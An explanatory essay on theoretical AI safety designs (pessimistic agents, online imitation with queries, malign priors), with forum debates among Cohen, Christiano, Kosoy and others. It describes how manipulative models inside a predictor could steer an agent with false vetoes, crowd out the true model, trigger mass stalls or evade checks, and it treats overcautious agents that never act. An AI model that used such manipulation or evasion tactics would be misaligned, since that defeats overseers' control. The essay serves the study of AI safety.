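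Delay makes testing even harder. Suppose A takes ten steps in a row, and the model predicts ruin only after the tenth. The mentor takes over for one step at a time, and the agent abandons A whenever it regains control. At 4.5% per step, the mentor's chance of getting ten steps in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At one attempt per second, the first such run would come after around a million years on average. The theorem that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor still holds, because it doesn't limit how long this takes.

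If the mentor never follows A, no test takes place. Paul Christiano points out in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* that a false hypothesis can stay almost as probable as the truth indefinitely if almost no evidence bears on it.

Christiano also warns that a learner can make many more bad decisions than a bound on its errors suggests. If it gets feedback on only 1% of its decisions, it makes, on average, 99 bad decisions without feedback for each error that is counted. An agent could follow a false veto many times before the mentor happens to expose it.

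As with BoMAI, manipulative models can therefore permanently hide plans that are better than the mentor's, except one that suits their purposes. The designers cannot fix this by removing every untested warning, because μ_E is itself an untested warning, and usually a false one. The agent cannot distinguish a warning that protects people from one that serves a manipulator.

### Crowding out the true model

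So far, the true model has always been in the top set. Suppose instead that ρ is 0.99 and that manipulative models have all but a millionth of the weight. The top set then contains only manipulative models. If they all value C at 1.0, the agent follows C. It does not defer to the mentor, because the mentor's prospects can never be worth more than 1.0.

To be sure of including μ, the designers would need a 1 − ρ below one millionth. If c_E is 2⁻²⁰, μ_E has only about 10⁻¹² of the weight, so 1 − ρ would have to be below that to be sure of including μ_E too. If 1 − ρ is between these two values, the agent recognizes false promises, but nothing guarantees that it will avoid unprecedented events that really would bring it reward, such as seizing control of its own reward.

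Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, raised a version of this problem for the imitator, which also consults only its leading models. He imagined deceptive models that copy the true model's predictions until the agent no longer consults it, and then all deviate at once. Cohen replied that he did not see how they could push the true model out, since the reciprocal of its weight never rises in expectation. Models that copy its predictions keep the same weight relative to it, so copying does not help them displace it. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but Doob's inequality limits that risk. The main danger is that manipulative models start with too much weight.

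Koen Holtman, another participant, gave an example of such a start. He supposed that there are ten billion equally probable models of the human and only one is correct. The rest behave well until the human is distracted, then all choose an action that kills the human. If the imitator uses only ten thousand of these models, the correct one is probably not among them. Cohen answered that wrong models lose their weight once they err, and that a strict enough setting keeps the correct model among those used. Holtman pointed out that under a looser setting, the first error kills the person who was supposed to correct it.

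The pessimistic agent chooses its top set by total weight rather than by a fixed number of models, but a similar counterexample applies to it. If the true model has 10⁻¹⁰ of the total weight and ranks last, it is in the top set only if 1 − ρ is less than about 10⁻¹⁰. Protection against an event with a c_E of 2⁻²⁰ would require a 1 − ρ of about 10⁻¹⁶.

The remedy is to raise ρ, or to let the mentor act first in the hope that this increases the true model's share. How far ρ must rise depends on M/T, the ratio of the manipulative models' prior weight to the true model's, which nobody has measured. Raising ρ reduces the risk of crowding out but increases the risk of steering and needless deferral, because if 1 − ρ is a thousand times smaller, a model needs only a thousandth as much weight to be guaranteed a veto.

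### Harm in familiar steps

An agent might cause harm by combining steps that the mentor has taken separately. Suppose the mentor has opened valve 1 on some days and valve 2 on others, but never both together, because that would mix two dangerous chemicals. The agent might open both, even though neither step is new. Kosoy makes the general point in the forum discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

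Theorem 11 can still cover this case, because an event may depend on the whole history. "Both valves are open" is an unprecedented event with a short description, so the agent probably won't open the second valve. The theorem could also cover "the chemicals have mixed", which includes every other way of mixing them. The designers don't have to foresee the particular sequence, as long as its result is new and simple enough to recognize.

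Kosoy suggests assuming that any dangerous strategy is very complex relative to the person the agent learns from, so that a simple hypothesis could not produce it. This is compatible with Theorem 11, which needs events to be simple only in the sense that a simple program can recognize them. For example, a simple program could detect a fire even if starting it took an elaborate plan.

Repetition is a harder case. If the mentor once poured 10 litres of waste into a river, the agent may do so too, because the act has a precedent. If the agent does this every day, each day's running total is new, but most totals don't have a short enough description for the theorem to apply. The theorem applies again when the total is about to pass a threshold that does, such as 1,000 litres. The agent then stops or the mentor takes over. If the damage becomes irreversible at 600 litres, this protection may come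 too late, unless "the damage is now irreversible" is itself a simple enough description.

Vetoes also weaken the agent's protection against delayed disasters. In the earlier tank example, the agent rejects the overflow plan, worth at most 0.39, because a safe plan is worth 0.8. But if a manipulative model vetoes every safe plan, the overflow plan may be the best one left. If the mentor would follow the safe plan, the difference in value gives the mentor at most a 20% chance of taking over at that step. Otherwise, the agent acts on its own and starts the overflow.

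The mentor may not notice what is coming. Cohen and Hutter similarly criticize designs that rely on a mentor to intervene, because people may fail to recognize a sequence that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. The best reply is again to apply the theorem to the earlier event of making an overflow likely, provided a model in the class can check for it.

### Events that are slow to check or long to describe

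Suppose the designers use the class of polynomial-time models, and the dangerous event is that some of the agent's payments add up to exactly a forbidden sum. With 100 payments, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections. Known methods for the general version of this problem take time that grows exponentially with the number of payments. If no polynomial-time method exists, the class contains no model that checks for the event, and Theorem 11 doesn't apply.

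A program could avoid the search by listing the relevant payments in advance, but the list might take 100 bits for 100 payments. The extra length makes c_E about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so 1 − ρ must be smaller by the same factor. The guarantee can therefore fail to cover an event because checking for it is too slow or because a fast check requires too long a program.

One answer is to rely on a broader event that is easy to check: the agent's total spending reaching the forbidden sum. If some of the payments add up to that sum, all of them together must add up to at least as much, so an agent that keeps its total below the sum cannot cause the hidden event either. But it may have to give up many harmless payments, and the protection ends if the mentor ever takes the total past the sum during ordinary business.

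Broad events help with complicated disasters too. Cohen's example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead", covers many ways of killing everyone. The constant c_E also counts only what μ_E adds to μ, so a check for mass death might need little extra code if the true model's program already tracks who is alive.

However, reasoners inside a manipulative model could look for harms that no simple event covers. If ρ protects only against events that take up to 20 extra bits to describe, they could steer toward one that takes 60. Their plan would still need a positive value under every model in the top set, including the models that check for simpler events. Nobody has shown whether a serious disaster would always set off one of those checks.

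### A mentor on permanent call

An agent that always deferred to the mentor would be useless, even though the third row of the table looks safe because the mentor acts. In the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform people.

A model that vetoes every action by predicting zero reward is refuted by the next reward, because the people running the agent keep all rewards above zero. But other models can predict the same thing for later steps. With 1 − ρ at 5 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 200 million models could each have enough weight to guarantee it a place in the top set. If each caused one deferral and the agent took one step per second, the mentor would be busy for about six years. This is an extreme case, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition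 eventually stops occurring.

A selective veto can permanently limit the agent's usefulness. If a model predicts zero reward only for actions the mentor would never take, the agent can avoid the veto by acting as the mentor would. It then has little reason to defer to the mentor, and it never refutes the model.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes Christiano's proposal to consult a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise act on a prediction of what the person would have said. A person may take minutes or hours over a decision that a machine makes in seconds, so this would save a lot of human time. But it would undermine Theorem 11, which relies on a real mentor acting at every deferral, because a manipulative model of the mentor could supply the prediction at a critical deferral.

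Emergencies are another problem, because the best response may be unprecedented. If the only way to stop a fire is to flood a building, and that has never been done before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave it to the mentor, who may be asleep. A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's forum post called such an agent "an interesting sort of conservative", one that won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

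### When every agent waits

Proposals for agents that ask for help usually assume that asking is safe. Kosoy states this assumption in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, in a sketch of a predictor that consults its user, and adds that the assumption "can and should be questioned". Christiano replied by asking whether all the aligned systems might block simultaneously, which he listed as an open problem but did not work out there.

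Suppose 10,000 pessimistic agents run power stations and share 100 mentors. If each agent defers 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten need a mentor at any moment, which the mentors can easily handle. If all 10,000 defer at once, each mentor has to handle 100 stations, and a station that needs an immediate decision may fail before a mentor gets to it.

Agents with the same prior are likely to stall together, even without manipulation. At first, a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers at steps with simple numbers, such as 1,000, so agents that start together will defer together. Starting them at different times would help, but not against models that predict disaster on a particular date or after a news event that every agent observes. Manipulative models could predict disaster at such a moment to cause a stall.

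Theorem 11 does not cover these failures, because its formal model assumes that the mentor always supplies an action as soon as the agent defers. If a real mentor takes an hour, the world changes in the meantime, and this may cause damage.

In reply to Christiano, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, instead of overseeing trillions of robots. This avoids thousands of projects stalling at once, but only if developers don't deploy many such agents before the research is done. Cohen and Hutter also allow the mentor to be a policy already known to be safe, which software could run for thousands of agents at once. That policy would have to handle the emergency well in every station, including those that manipulated agents had already brought close to disaster.

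## Imitating a human and asking when models disagree

False warnings can steer the pessimistic agent because they change how it ranks its plans. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that predicts what a human demonstrator would do next and does the same, without comparing plans or seeking reward. When its leading models of the demonstrator disagree, it may ask the demonstrator to act instead.

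Earlier theory on imitation covered only settings that restart, where the effects of a mistake end at the next restart. Cohen and colleagues allow a single history that never restarts, so one mistake can change everything that follows. Their example is a sales representative who writes to clients and cannot start a relationship over.

### Acting on the lowest probability

Each of the imitator's models gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take, given the history. Bayes' rule changes the models' weights only when the demonstrator acts, because the imitator's own actions are no evidence about the person. At each step, the imitator does the following:

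1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small positive number.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. The lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

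Suppose two models of how someone handles email are plausible. Model A gives "reply now" a probability of 90% and "wait" 10%, while model B gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator replies on its own with probability 60%, waits with probability 10%, and asks the person with the remaining 30%. If A is true, the total probability of waiting is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 13%. The person alone would have waited 10% of the time, so waiting is now 1.3 times as likely, a factor of 1 + θ.

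If the two models start with equal weight and α is 1%, removing B from the list takes about 20 answers on average, or about 68 steps at a 30% chance of asking. The imitator then acts alone, replying 90% of the time and waiting 10%. It asks only when its models disagree, even if the person is unpredictable.

Suppose B is manipulative. It copies A until one day it gives a probability of 100% to sending a stranger the password, while A gives that action zero. The lowest probability for every action is now zero, so the person chooses, and B loses all its weight when the person does something else.

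A false warning against an action has less effect here than in the pessimistic agent, because the probability it removes goes to the demonstrator rather than to a rival plan. It can still have some effect. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says a manipulative model's best remaining option might be to lower the probability of a particular action. If the person chooses between two actions by a fair coin and the model gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator asks the person 10% of the time, and the total probabilities, including the person's choices when asked, become 45% and 55%. But the model loses weight, on average, each time the imitator asks.

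Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation. A travel agency employee picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, and a client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the requests.

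### What the theorems say

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, k the number of possible actions, and

s = k · (24/w + 12) / α³.

All the theorems assume prior support, which here means that w is above zero. Theorem 2 says that the true model is among the plausible ones at every step with probability at least

1 − α/w.

The proof uses the same argument about the reciprocal of the true model's weight as the pessimistic agent's safety theorem.

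Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks by showing that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most s. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. The factor 1/α³ arises because a plausible model can have as little as a fraction α of the weight in a mixture of leading models. The mixture becomes accurate with or without that model, so the model must become accurate too, but its errors can be about 1/α times as large as the mixture's. The proof squares these errors and sums them over up to 1/α models. The bound uses θ³ because the imitator gets evidence about a disagreement only when it asks.

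By Theorem 3, the imitator's own action probabilities approach the demonstrator's if the true model stays plausible. An imitator of the coin-flipping mentor would therefore have action probabilities that approach 50/50, unlike the pessimistic agent's.

Theorem 5 concerns any bad event B that might happen within t steps. Let P_D be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time. Let P_I be the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible throughout. Then

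P_I ≤ t² · s / [ln R − 3 · ln ln(1 + R^(1/3))]³, where R = t² · s / (27 · P_D).

The total probability of B under the imitator is at most this bound plus α/w.

The proof starts from the factor of 1 + θ in the email example. While the true model is plausible, the imitator's own probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's, and asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. The probability of a whole history under the imitator is therefore at most its probability under the demonstrator times the product of 1 + θ over its steps. If θ were 1% for 100 steps, the product would be about 2.7. The final bound is much weaker because Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, and B might happen in exactly those rare histories where the imitator keeps asking for an unusually long time.

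The bounds are extremely weak in practice. If w is 0.1, α is 0.001 and there are two actions, s is about 5 × 10¹¹, and Theorem 1 sets no useful limit on how often the imitator asks during the first 500 billion steps, or about 16,000 years at one step per second. Theorem 5 guarantees that P_I stays below 1% over 1,000 steps only if P_D is below about 10^−1,600,000. In the restaurant simulation, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models started with equal weight, but the imitator asked only a few hundred times. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bounds grow with the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible.

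The result is much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. If P_D is zero, multiplying it by 1 + θ still gives zero, so the total probability of B is at most α/w, or 1% in this example, however large s is. This guarantee does not depend on the event's description, whereas the pessimistic agent's guarantee weakens as the event gets harder to describe. It also compares the imitator with a person who acted from the start. This closes a gap in the pessimistic agent's theorem, which does not rule out a catastrophe that the mentor causes after taking over in a situation the agent created.

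Theorem 5 also requires a "fair" setting, where neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Kosoy objects in the forum discussion that a user taking an action is a physically different event from an AI taking it, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

### Why this limits hidden optimizers

Cohen presented the work as a bound on what could be accomplished by "mesa-optimizers", which are optimizers with their own goals that arise inside a predictor. To accomplish anything through the imitator's actions, such an optimizer has to make some event more likely than it would be if the person were acting. Theorem 5 limits this increase for every event, and applying it doesn't require identifying the optimizer or knowing its goals.

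Cohen thinks we should look for a solution in prediction. An optimizer could be hidden in the models that forecast each plan's consequences, but not in an ideal planner, which only works out those consequences and picks the best plan. The imitator's error bounds are loose, but they hold for finite runs, unlike the pessimistic agent's results on forecasting.

The guarantees cover only the imitator's outputs. One participant noted that a manipulative model might instead act through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, and Cohen agreed that this was worth pointing out.

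### A person is smaller than the world

Assuming that the prior includes the true model is a strong assumption for BoMAI and the pessimistic agent, because their world models have to cover everything that affects their observations, possibly including the computer they run on. The imitator's prior only has to include a true model of the demonstrator. Cohen points out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, so it doesn't have to contain a model of itself. It also never has to learn how the world responds to its actions.

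The advantage is smaller if events outside the task influence the person. If the demonstrator reads the news each morning and the imitator does not, a model that gives exactly the right probabilities for the demonstrator's next email has to include the probabilities of different headlines, and so much of the outside world. Letting the imitator see the same news would help.

Cohen and colleagues call prior support infeasible in many realistic contexts, because any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible that the imitator will keep a bad event unlikely if it is unlikely under the best available model of the person, but they have not proved this. The designers also have to guess w to choose α, and the paper offers no general method for that.

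### Christiano's hard case

Christiano asked how the number of questions depends on w, and gave an example where it has to be about 1/w, even if the person is completely predictable. There are N equally probable hypotheses about the person, of which one is correct, and N decisions to make:

- At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all N − 1 bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action.
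- At each of the other decisions, one bad hypothesis rejects the correct action as catastrophic. All the remaining hypotheses predict it.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 999 agree and one dissents at the first decision, whichever kind of decision it is. Following the majority would be right 999 times out of 1,000 and catastrophic once. A Bayes mixture's error bound of about 10 bits easily allows one mistake, but a learner that must avoid the catastrophe has to ask the human.

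Most answers eliminate only the one model that disagreed, so the learner may have to ask up to 1,000 times, or about 500 on average if the catastrophic decision comes at a random time. Cohen agreed that no better dependence on w is possible in this case and said that his own bound is worse. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a real person, which would make it impossible to ask 1/w questions.

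### How long questions stay cheap

Cohen replied that in the real world, an early answer would remove far more than one wrong hypothesis. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the wrong models that outweigh the true one to have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each answer removes at least half of those that remain. A million such models would be gone after about 20 answers, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/w.

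Even the logarithm is 10¹⁴ at Christiano's estimate of w. If each answer carried 1,000 bits of evidence, removing every heavier rival could still take a hundred billion answers. The imitator may need far fewer, since it can ignore any difference between models that never leads to different actions.

Cohen was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, he expects the remaining rivals to be models that could predict the person correctly but deliberately err at moments they choose. From then on, the number of questions would depend on M/T, the ratio of the manipulative models' prior weight to the true model's, and no longer on the tiny w. Kosoy sketched a different algorithm, for predictable humans, in which the number of questions also depends on this ratio.

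The number of questions might be smaller still if many manipulative models erred at the same moment, because one answer would remove them all. Cohen expected this, since some moments are much better for manipulation than others. Spreading the errors out would wear down the people who answer questions, but he argued that no single model gains from contributing to this. Christiano answered that if all the models erred at the same moment, the imitator would almost certainly ask then, so a competent model would do better to err at another. Cohen replied that a model that errs triggers a question whenever the true model is plausible, so choosing a moment when fewer models err does not help it.

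Christiano and Cohen did not settle this, and the theorems cover none of it. Christiano said that the logarithmic phase needs its own proof if people mostly rely on it, and that the phase must end if manipulative models exist at all. Cohen agreed that a formal analysis was worthwhile, but worried that it would amount to restating his informal argument in mathematics and calling it an assumption.

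### No better than the person

A participant in the discussion objected that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, and that people will have a strong incentive to use another kind of AI if it can be superhuman. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the ability of the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter also compare their pessimistic agent favorably with an imitator on this point, though they have only informal arguments that it would significantly outperform a human mentor. In the coin example, it earns more than its mentor, while a perfect imitator would earn the same.

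Cohen said he agreed completely with the objection. In his view, the imitator solves a prediction problem, and its method can also be used inside agents that plan. For example, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using it to restrain a reward maximizer.

The same limit is an argument for safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An AI that did so and then let everyone die would be a very bad imitation of a human because it would be easy to tell apart from one.

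They also answer an argument by David Krueger that an imitator might learn to pursue a person's goal optimally, because "do this optimally" can be a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". They reply that no person in the training data seizes the world's resources to ensure success, though doing so might be optimal. A model that behaved like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimizer in a few would also be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

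Another reply is that many imitators could achieve more together than one person. In Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with a team of imitators, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. One defender of the scheme argued that this only lengthens the period of imitation, so the designers can compensate with a smaller α, with limited downside. Cohen expected the bounds to carry over between rounds but grow each time. Another participant doubted that the scheme would work with imitations of humans, because humans themselves have bad safety properties.

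*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests predicting people who do not exist yet, such as more capable future researchers. The predictor could then produce better work than anyone in its data, though not better than every conceivable human could produce.

Combining many imitated decisions also requires each one to be very accurate. If every decision made a catastrophe 1.01 times as likely as it would be under the person, 1,000 decisions could make it about 21,000 times as likely. A factor of 1.001 could make it about 2.7 times as likely. Christiano therefore wanted the excess risk per decision to be around one divided by the number of decisions, and estimated that the number of questions must grow at least in inverse proportion to the permitted excess. Cohen thought the imitator could achieve this but had not proved it. His bound on the overall difference between the imitator's history and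 the person's does not approach zero as the imitator collects more data.

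## How much prior weight manipulative models have

Both the number of questions an imitator has to ask in the long run and the pessimism level the pessimistic agent needs depend on M/T, the total prior weight of manipulative models divided by that of the true model. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and thought the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did too. Cohen's best guess was that the true model takes fewer bits to specify than an effective manipulative one, which suggests a small ratio.

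### Where the ratio enters each guarantee

The pessimistic agent's risk of causing an unprecedented event is at most (1 − ρ)/(c_E · w(μ)), so its designers want w(μ) to be high. Letting the mentor act first raises w(μ) by removing models that predict the mentor's practice badly. But manipulative models that predict the practice as well as μ keep their weight relative to μ. If all the manipulative models predict this well, w(μ) can't rise above about T/(M + T), however long the practice lasts.

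The same ceiling applies to the imitator's α, which has to be well below T/(M + T) because the risk of losing the true model is at most α/w. The limit s on the imitator's asking grows with the fourth power of 1/w. The table applies the earlier formulas to two ratios, with a 1% risk allowed for each agent, an event with a c_E of 2⁻²⁰, and two possible actions for the imitator.

| | M/T = 10 | M/T = 2¹⁰⁰ |
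|---|---|---|
| Highest weight of the true model after practice | 1/11 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Pessimistic agent: required 1 − ρ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Imitator: required α | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |
| Imitator: limit s on asking | 7 × 10¹¹ | 10¹²⁸ |

Ebtekar and Cohen's successor to the pessimistic agent is much less sensitive to prior weight, because its limit on calls for help depends on 1/w(μ) only through its logarithm. With L at 2²⁰ and γ at 0.99, the limit is about 250 million steps for a ratio of 10 and 7 billion for a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. However, this agent plans with the Bayes mixture, so if manipulative models have nearly all the weight, they still determine which familiar plans it follows.

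BoMAI's memory penalty is meant to make M/T small without anyone having to estimate it. By Lemma 4, the ratio of the combined weight of all models larger than μ to the weight of μ shrinks to zero as β does. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, every accurate non-benign model is larger than μ, so the designers can make the ratio for those models as small as they like by lowering β. But if some manipulative model needs less memory than μ, as in the earlier example of a model that saves 45,000 cells, lowering β increases that model's weight relative to μ's. M/T includes the combined weight of all manipulative models, although only the heaviest of them can control BoMAI.

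### Kosoy's rule for when to ask

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a predictor that uses M directly. Suppose every question about the person has the answer 0 or 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The predictor discards a hypothesis as soon as it is wrong, and the others keep their prior weights. Let p₀ be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The rule is:

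- If p₀ > p₁ + M, or if p₁ = 0, answer 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + M, or if p₀ = 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the person.

Cohen explained that manipulative models can shift the comparison by at most M, so a side that leads by more than M would also lead without them. If M is 0.1 and the two sides have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, at least 0.4 of the larger side's weight comes from models that aren't manipulative, which is still more than 0.3. When all remaining hypotheses agree, no lead is needed, because the true hypothesis is among them.

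The number of questions follows from how much each answer removes:

1. The predictor asks only when the two sides differ by at most M. Each answer therefore removes at least half of the amount by which the total remaining weight exceeds M. The total starts at 1 or less, so it falls to 2M within about log₂(1/M) questions.
2. After that, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis, because both sides have some. Kosoy discards every hypothesis lighter than T at the outset, so a total weight of 2M contains at most 2M/T hypotheses.

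Ignoring constant factors, the predictor queries the person at most log(1/M) + M/T times. If M is 2⁻⁵⁰ and M/T is 10, the bound is about 60 queries. If M/T is 2¹⁰⁰, the second term alone is about 10³⁰, and answering that many queries at one per second would take about 4 × 10²² years. No predictor would run that long, so in practice the bound would allow a query before every decision.

The designers must know an upper bound on M and a lower bound on T. Kosoy granted that these are hard to determine, but expected any alignment method to need similar parameters. She also assumed that asking is always safe, and that a predictor is safe if it uses any part of the prior that contains no manipulative models. She wanted a formal justification for the second assumption.

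Kosoy was fairly sure that the restriction to two answers and definite predictions was a technical matter. Cohen was more cautious about random behavior, since probabilities that shrink to zero can still add up to infinity. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for predictable people. For unpredictable ones, he expected the number of questions to grow with (M/T)², because a model can manipulate through many small shifts in probability. That would mean about 100 questions if M/T is 10, and about 10⁶⁰ if it is 2¹⁰⁰.

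M/T may overstate the problem, because it measures the total weight of manipulative models rather than their number. Cohen pointed out that if a single manipulative model has n times the weight of the true one, one question is enough to interrupt it. Christiano answered that if a manipulative model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding bits to it gives about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are still shorter than the true one. Variants that err at the same moment would all fail together, but the added bits could make them err at different moments.

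Christiano then considered designers who will answer only a billion questions and face a billion competent manipulative models. He argued that they would lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for manipulation, since otherwise some model must have passed up a better one. Cohen replied that the predictor doesn't save its questions for the moments when manipulation would be worth most, because it asks one whenever a model with enough weight disagrees. He also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a question, not the total number, so delaying manipulation for long enough could count as success.

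### Why the ratio might be enormous

Christiano's simplest argument is that a difference of 100 bits is only one part in ten billion if models are a trillion bits long. He would be surprised if the shortest intended model and the shortest manipulative model were much closer in length than that, and a model that is 100 bits shorter has 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight.

Cohen thought the difference would favor the true model because a manipulative model has to compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the right answer should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and if the long one simulates a human, this saves bits because humans are compressible. He added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the simplest model without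 further protection. Cohen said this was his main view, but he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

A more specific reason for a large ratio is that, as described earlier, simulators can leave out most of the code for locating the agent's data. Kosoy and Christiano call this code the "bridge rule".

Suppose a direct model uses 300 bits for physics and 200 for the bridge rule, for a total of 500. A manipulative model uses 300 bits to specify the simulators' universe, 40 to read out their broadcast, and 60 to pick our agent's data from the 2⁶⁰ sequences they consider worth imitating, for a total of 400. The manipulative model therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight of the direct one.

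### Would we be living in a simulation?

Kosoy first thought that a ratio this large would make the problem moot. The ratio should be modest unless a hypothesis about manipulative simulators greatly compresses the laws of our universe. If it does, Kosoy reasoned, we are almost certainly inside such a simulation, and AI risk is a minor concern by comparison, since the simulators will probably switch the simulation off once the relevant part is over.

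Christiano objected that the best short program for making predictions need not describe how reality works. It will probably include reasoning about which aspects of reality matter for the predictions, but that is not evidence that reality contains such reasoning. Kosoy's argument also works only if the prior that people write down matches their real beliefs very closely. Christiano expected many mismatches that simulators could exploit, including mistakes about how to weigh the fact of one's own existence.

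Kosoy asked how simulators could make the laws of physics more compressible. The simulators would have to explain something like the values of physical constants, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values fitted a simulation that did not exist.

She later marked her argument as wrong. Elsewhere in the thread, she agreed with Christiano that a simulation hypothesis can explain why the agent finds itself at a point suitable for an attack, and so can shorten the bridge rule "by a lot". In the illustration above, the physics is equally long on both sides, and the whole 100-bit lead comes from locating the data. The constants of nature do not have to fit anything. Cole Wyeth was originally sceptical for a similar reason. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he recalls thinking that if an ideal predictor takes simulators seriously, people should too, in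 which case it is not really an attack.

### Repairing the prior

If manipulative models lead because of the complexity of bridge rules, a different prior might remove their lead. Cohen had wondered whether, if one manipulative model can beat the true model on data from our world, another could beat the first on data from the simulators' world, and so on. Christiano thought not, because the first manipulative model wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, and he saw no reason for that to happen again.

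Kosoy proposed a prior that treats physics and bridge rules differently. It generates a hypothesis as follows:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This represents the physics.
2. Draw a number n with probability proportional to 1/n^(1+a), where a is a small positive number.
3. Build a finite automaton with n states and a completely random table. A finite automaton has no memory except its current state. It reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in the table.
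4. Feed the program's output through the automaton. What comes out is the prediction.

Very large automata are common under this rule. When a is 0.01, about 87% have more than a million states. Kosoy's idea is that physics should have a short description but may take long to compute, while a bridge rule should be easy to compute but may have a long description. Since every hypothesis already comes with a large budget for its bridge rule, simulators should no longer gain by shortening theirs. She hoped for a theorem that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with similar information, would reach similar beliefs as a approaches zero. The new prior differs from the universal prior by only a constant factor, but the advantage it is meant to remove is also only a constant factor.

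Christiano had tried something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes. A very short program can run all possible programs in turn. If the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the bridge rule, the rule can pick out whichever computation fits the data, and the division between physics and bridge rule breaks down.

Kosoy answered that moving everything into the bridge rule makes a hypothesis far less likely, because the automaton is random. To pick out a program of n bits, the automaton needs about n states connected in a particular way. In a random automaton with m states, the probability of this is roughly m⁻ⁿ. If n is 100 and m is 1,000, that is about 10⁻³⁰⁰, while the universal prior gives the program itself a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

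The same calculation raises a difficulty that the two did not discuss. If locating our agent's sensor takes 20 more specially connected states than reading the simulators' broadcast, the direct model takes about 200 more bits to specify in an automaton with 1,000 states. The simulators might then keep their advantage in another form. The theorem Kosoy hopes for would have to rule this out.

Christiano worried more broadly that a designer who tries to write down the right prior has to get everything right, including the choice of programming language, because any remaining gap might be open to attack. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because a prior that favors universes of a certain kind also favors simulators who evolved in them. These simulators will tend to share the bias and aim at universes like their own, which makes them worse at imitating ours. Most biases should therefore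 change M and T by similar amounts.

Kosoy returned to these questions in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), which lists bridge rules and malign priors among its topics. In the earlier thread, she had suggested using infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only those parts of reality that the available computing power can model. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she also considers an "atheist prior" that would use knowledge about potential simulators to exclude hypotheses involving them, but warns that it might be very difficult to build.

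Christiano preferred to make the agent reason as well as its attackers. If simulators notice that some decisions matter more than others and simulate only those, the agent should notice this too, and give more weight to being in one of those situations. In the illustration above, an honest model could then use the same short list of 2⁶⁰ important sequences and would no longer need a 200-bit bridge rule. The designers wouldn't have to foresee each flaw in the prior, but they would need an agent that can match the reasoning of a very advanced civilization. Christiano thought that if the agent couldn't do this, the designers would be in trouble for other reasons anyway. Kosoy said she did not understand the proposal.

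### Can an honest model take the same shortcut?

The universal prior may already contain the honest model that this approach calls for. It would pick a sequence that somebody uses for an important decision and then continue it truthfully. Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021) argues that such a program is shorter than one that reaches the same list of sequences by way of simulated beings. In a discussion with Christiano, Cohen estimated how many bits each would need:

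| What the program has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| Beings with goals emerge | 18 |
| Their program has not yet begun to print | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control what it prints | 40 |
| They decide to imitate data behind important decisions | 15 |
| They decide to manipulate the result | 5 |
| Total for the manipulative program | 96 |
| Honest program that selects such data directly | 30 |

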